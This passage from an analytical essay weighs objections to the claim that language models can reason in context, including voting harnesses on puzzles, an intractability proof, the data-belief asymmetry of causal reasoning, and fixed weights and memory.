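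The software around the model kept track of the position, divided up the work and counted votes, but it did not work out any moves. Voting could select a correct move only if at least one of the model's replies contained it. Each time, the model applied a general instruction to a particular arrangement of disks and worked out what would follow, which is a modest sort of in-context reasoning. The model did not complete the puzzle on its own, and the result is not evidence that it could have.

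People divided the task into single moves and put the strategy in the prompt. Providing the strategy was a smaller contribution than it sounds, because it is the one language models suggest most often when they aren't given one. Even so, Meyerson and colleagues say plainly that they tested execution, not insight. In early trials, they also had models propose and vote on the divisions themselves, with promising results on multiplying long numbers. But some problems may have no useful division into small steps, or none that anyone can find in a reasonable time.

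Whether the model or its tools deserve the credit matters less for premise 3 than for ranking models. The premise is that tools cannot remove the limitation, and a vote counter is one of the simplest tools. Nobody changed the model's layers, its weights or the way it writes one token after another, which counts against calling the system the "major redesign" LeCun asked for, as a sceptic might.

A more serious difficulty is that voting works only if the model is usually right. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, again with the strategy in the prompt. Models made most moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those moves, collecting more votes makes a wrong move more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct move wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of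 three votes, and under 2% when it needs a lead of ten. This is also a problem for Arbuzov and colleagues, who expect reasoning mistakes to differ from one attempt to the next. With voting, o4-mini could not get reliably past 11 checkers on each side, a puzzle of 143 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé got further by giving the model more context. When its replies disagreed, their software prompted it to plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then pooled its predictions for the current move. With this method, o4-mini reached 13 checkers a side, or 195 moves. GPT-5.2 got some moves wrong when asked for them in isolation but right in the middle of a plan. The difficult moves also varied between models, which suggests that they don't reflect a general limit of language models. Still, 195 moves is far fewer than a million, and nobody has shown that a suitable arrangement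 exists for every task.

### An intractability proof

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that applies much more broadly, to any attempt to create human-like minds by computation. As Kempt and Lavie summarise it, human thinking may be a form of computation, but recreating it is intractable even under idealised conditions, because the resources required grow impossibly fast. If so, engineers have no hope of building a human-like mind with a larger language model or anything else that uses the same methods.

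Kempt and Lavie take this to mean that recreating human-level thought is mathematically impossible, which is a stronger claim than that it is intractable. When computer scientists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that no method solves every case in a reasonable time, though many cases may still be easy. Finding weights that exactly fit a set of examples is intractable in this sense even for some networks of three neurons. Engineers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights, because the weights don't have to be perfect and real data is rarely as hard as the worst case. Applying a proof of this type to AI research requires showing that its assumptions cover the data and learning methods researchers use.

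Kempt and Lavie object that reasoning models already do more than the proof would lead one to expect, including correcting their own mistakes. Such examples cannot refute a theorem, but they can show that it is about something other than in-context reasoning. The proof concerns recreating human-like thought, and a system could draw sound conclusions from a prompt without otherwise behaving like a person. The proof is also not specific to language models. If it rules out human-like minds however engineers try to build them, it gives no reason to think that next-token prediction is the problem, as premise 3 requires.

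### Causes that the data leave open

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, also in 2024, argued that prediction from data cannot amount to causal reasoning. According to Kempt and Lavie, Felin and Holweg distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from how people interpret the world, through theories about what causes what. These theories give people expectations that do not come from the data, including about what is impossible. On this view, language models have no such theories and no experience of the world, so they cannot strictly deduce anything about it. Felin and Holweg call the difference the "data-belief asymmetry".

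The argument is right that a record of which events occur together doesn't, by itself, establish what causes what. For example, records of people carrying umbrellas on wet days aren't enough to tell whether the umbrellas cause the rain, though someone who knows how rain works can rule that out without a test. But a language model's training data also contains physics textbooks, reports of experiments and explicit statements about causes. People get much of their own causal knowledge from these sources. Models can now also run small experiments, as they do to work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

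The argument also conflates discovering causes with reasoning from them. A model that could never find out why rain falls might still take a causal rule from its prompt and apply it correctly. It needs no experience of tovels to deduce that Pim wears green. If Felin and Holweg have found a limit, it is mainly one of data, and developers could reduce it by training models on images, measurements and the results of the models' own actions. Models trained this way could still learn by predicting tokens.

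Bakshi argues more broadly that something other than scale is missing. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. One constraint is that symbols must connect to something besides other symbols. In law, an agent whose words have no link to the shared world cannot serve as a witness. Bakshi admits that some constraints may be less fundamental than he suggests, or that designs already in development may overcome them. A system could fail to qualify as a witness or a party to a contract and still follow an argument, so his list, if correct, would support a different case against the intelligence of language models, one that does not depend on reasoning.

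### Weights that stay fixed

Another objection is that a model's weights do not change while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is missing from the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt. LeCun says in his slides that language models have "no memory", and lists persistent memory among the requirements for a more advanced machine.

This seems to be an objection about memory, whereas premise 2 is only about what a model does with the material in its context. A person can follow a proof even if they forget it an hour later.

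In long projects, though, memory and reasoning are harder to separate. A mathematician who spends two years on a problem relies on results from the first month and gets better at the kind of step the problem requires. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the ARC games without its earlier reasoning, which suggests that forgetting can also make a system look much worse at reasoning. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually improve at a task as they repeat it, whereas their ordinary models got worse.

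One remedy is to store what the model learns outside the network. Han and colleagues propose a reasoning network that sees only a small amount of text at a time and learns through rewards when to read from and write to a large external memory. With less text in view, the network should have fewer chance correlations to exploit, and it could reason about a new subject once someone had added the relevant facts to the memory. They also discuss the opposing view that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable. Most people who are told that a man's coffee is unbearably hot expect him to pour it into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one, and it is unclear whether they infer this or remember what people do. Han and colleagues reply that a system may combine knowledge and reasoning for efficiency as long as it can also separate them.

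The other remedy is to keep training the model on what happens to it. The transformer design allows this, although new training can overwrite what a network learned before. Models are also worse at combining facts from their weights than facts from their prompts, as they were in the Wikidata experiment. A model that moved each day's discoveries into its weights would remember them, but it might reason less well with them than it did when they were in its context.

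A language model is still a language model if it keeps notes, or if its developers update its weights every night by the usual methods. Keeping the weights fixed is just what developers do now. It limits how long a model can sustain a line of thought and how much it improves with practice, but it does not stop the model from drawing conclusions from its context.
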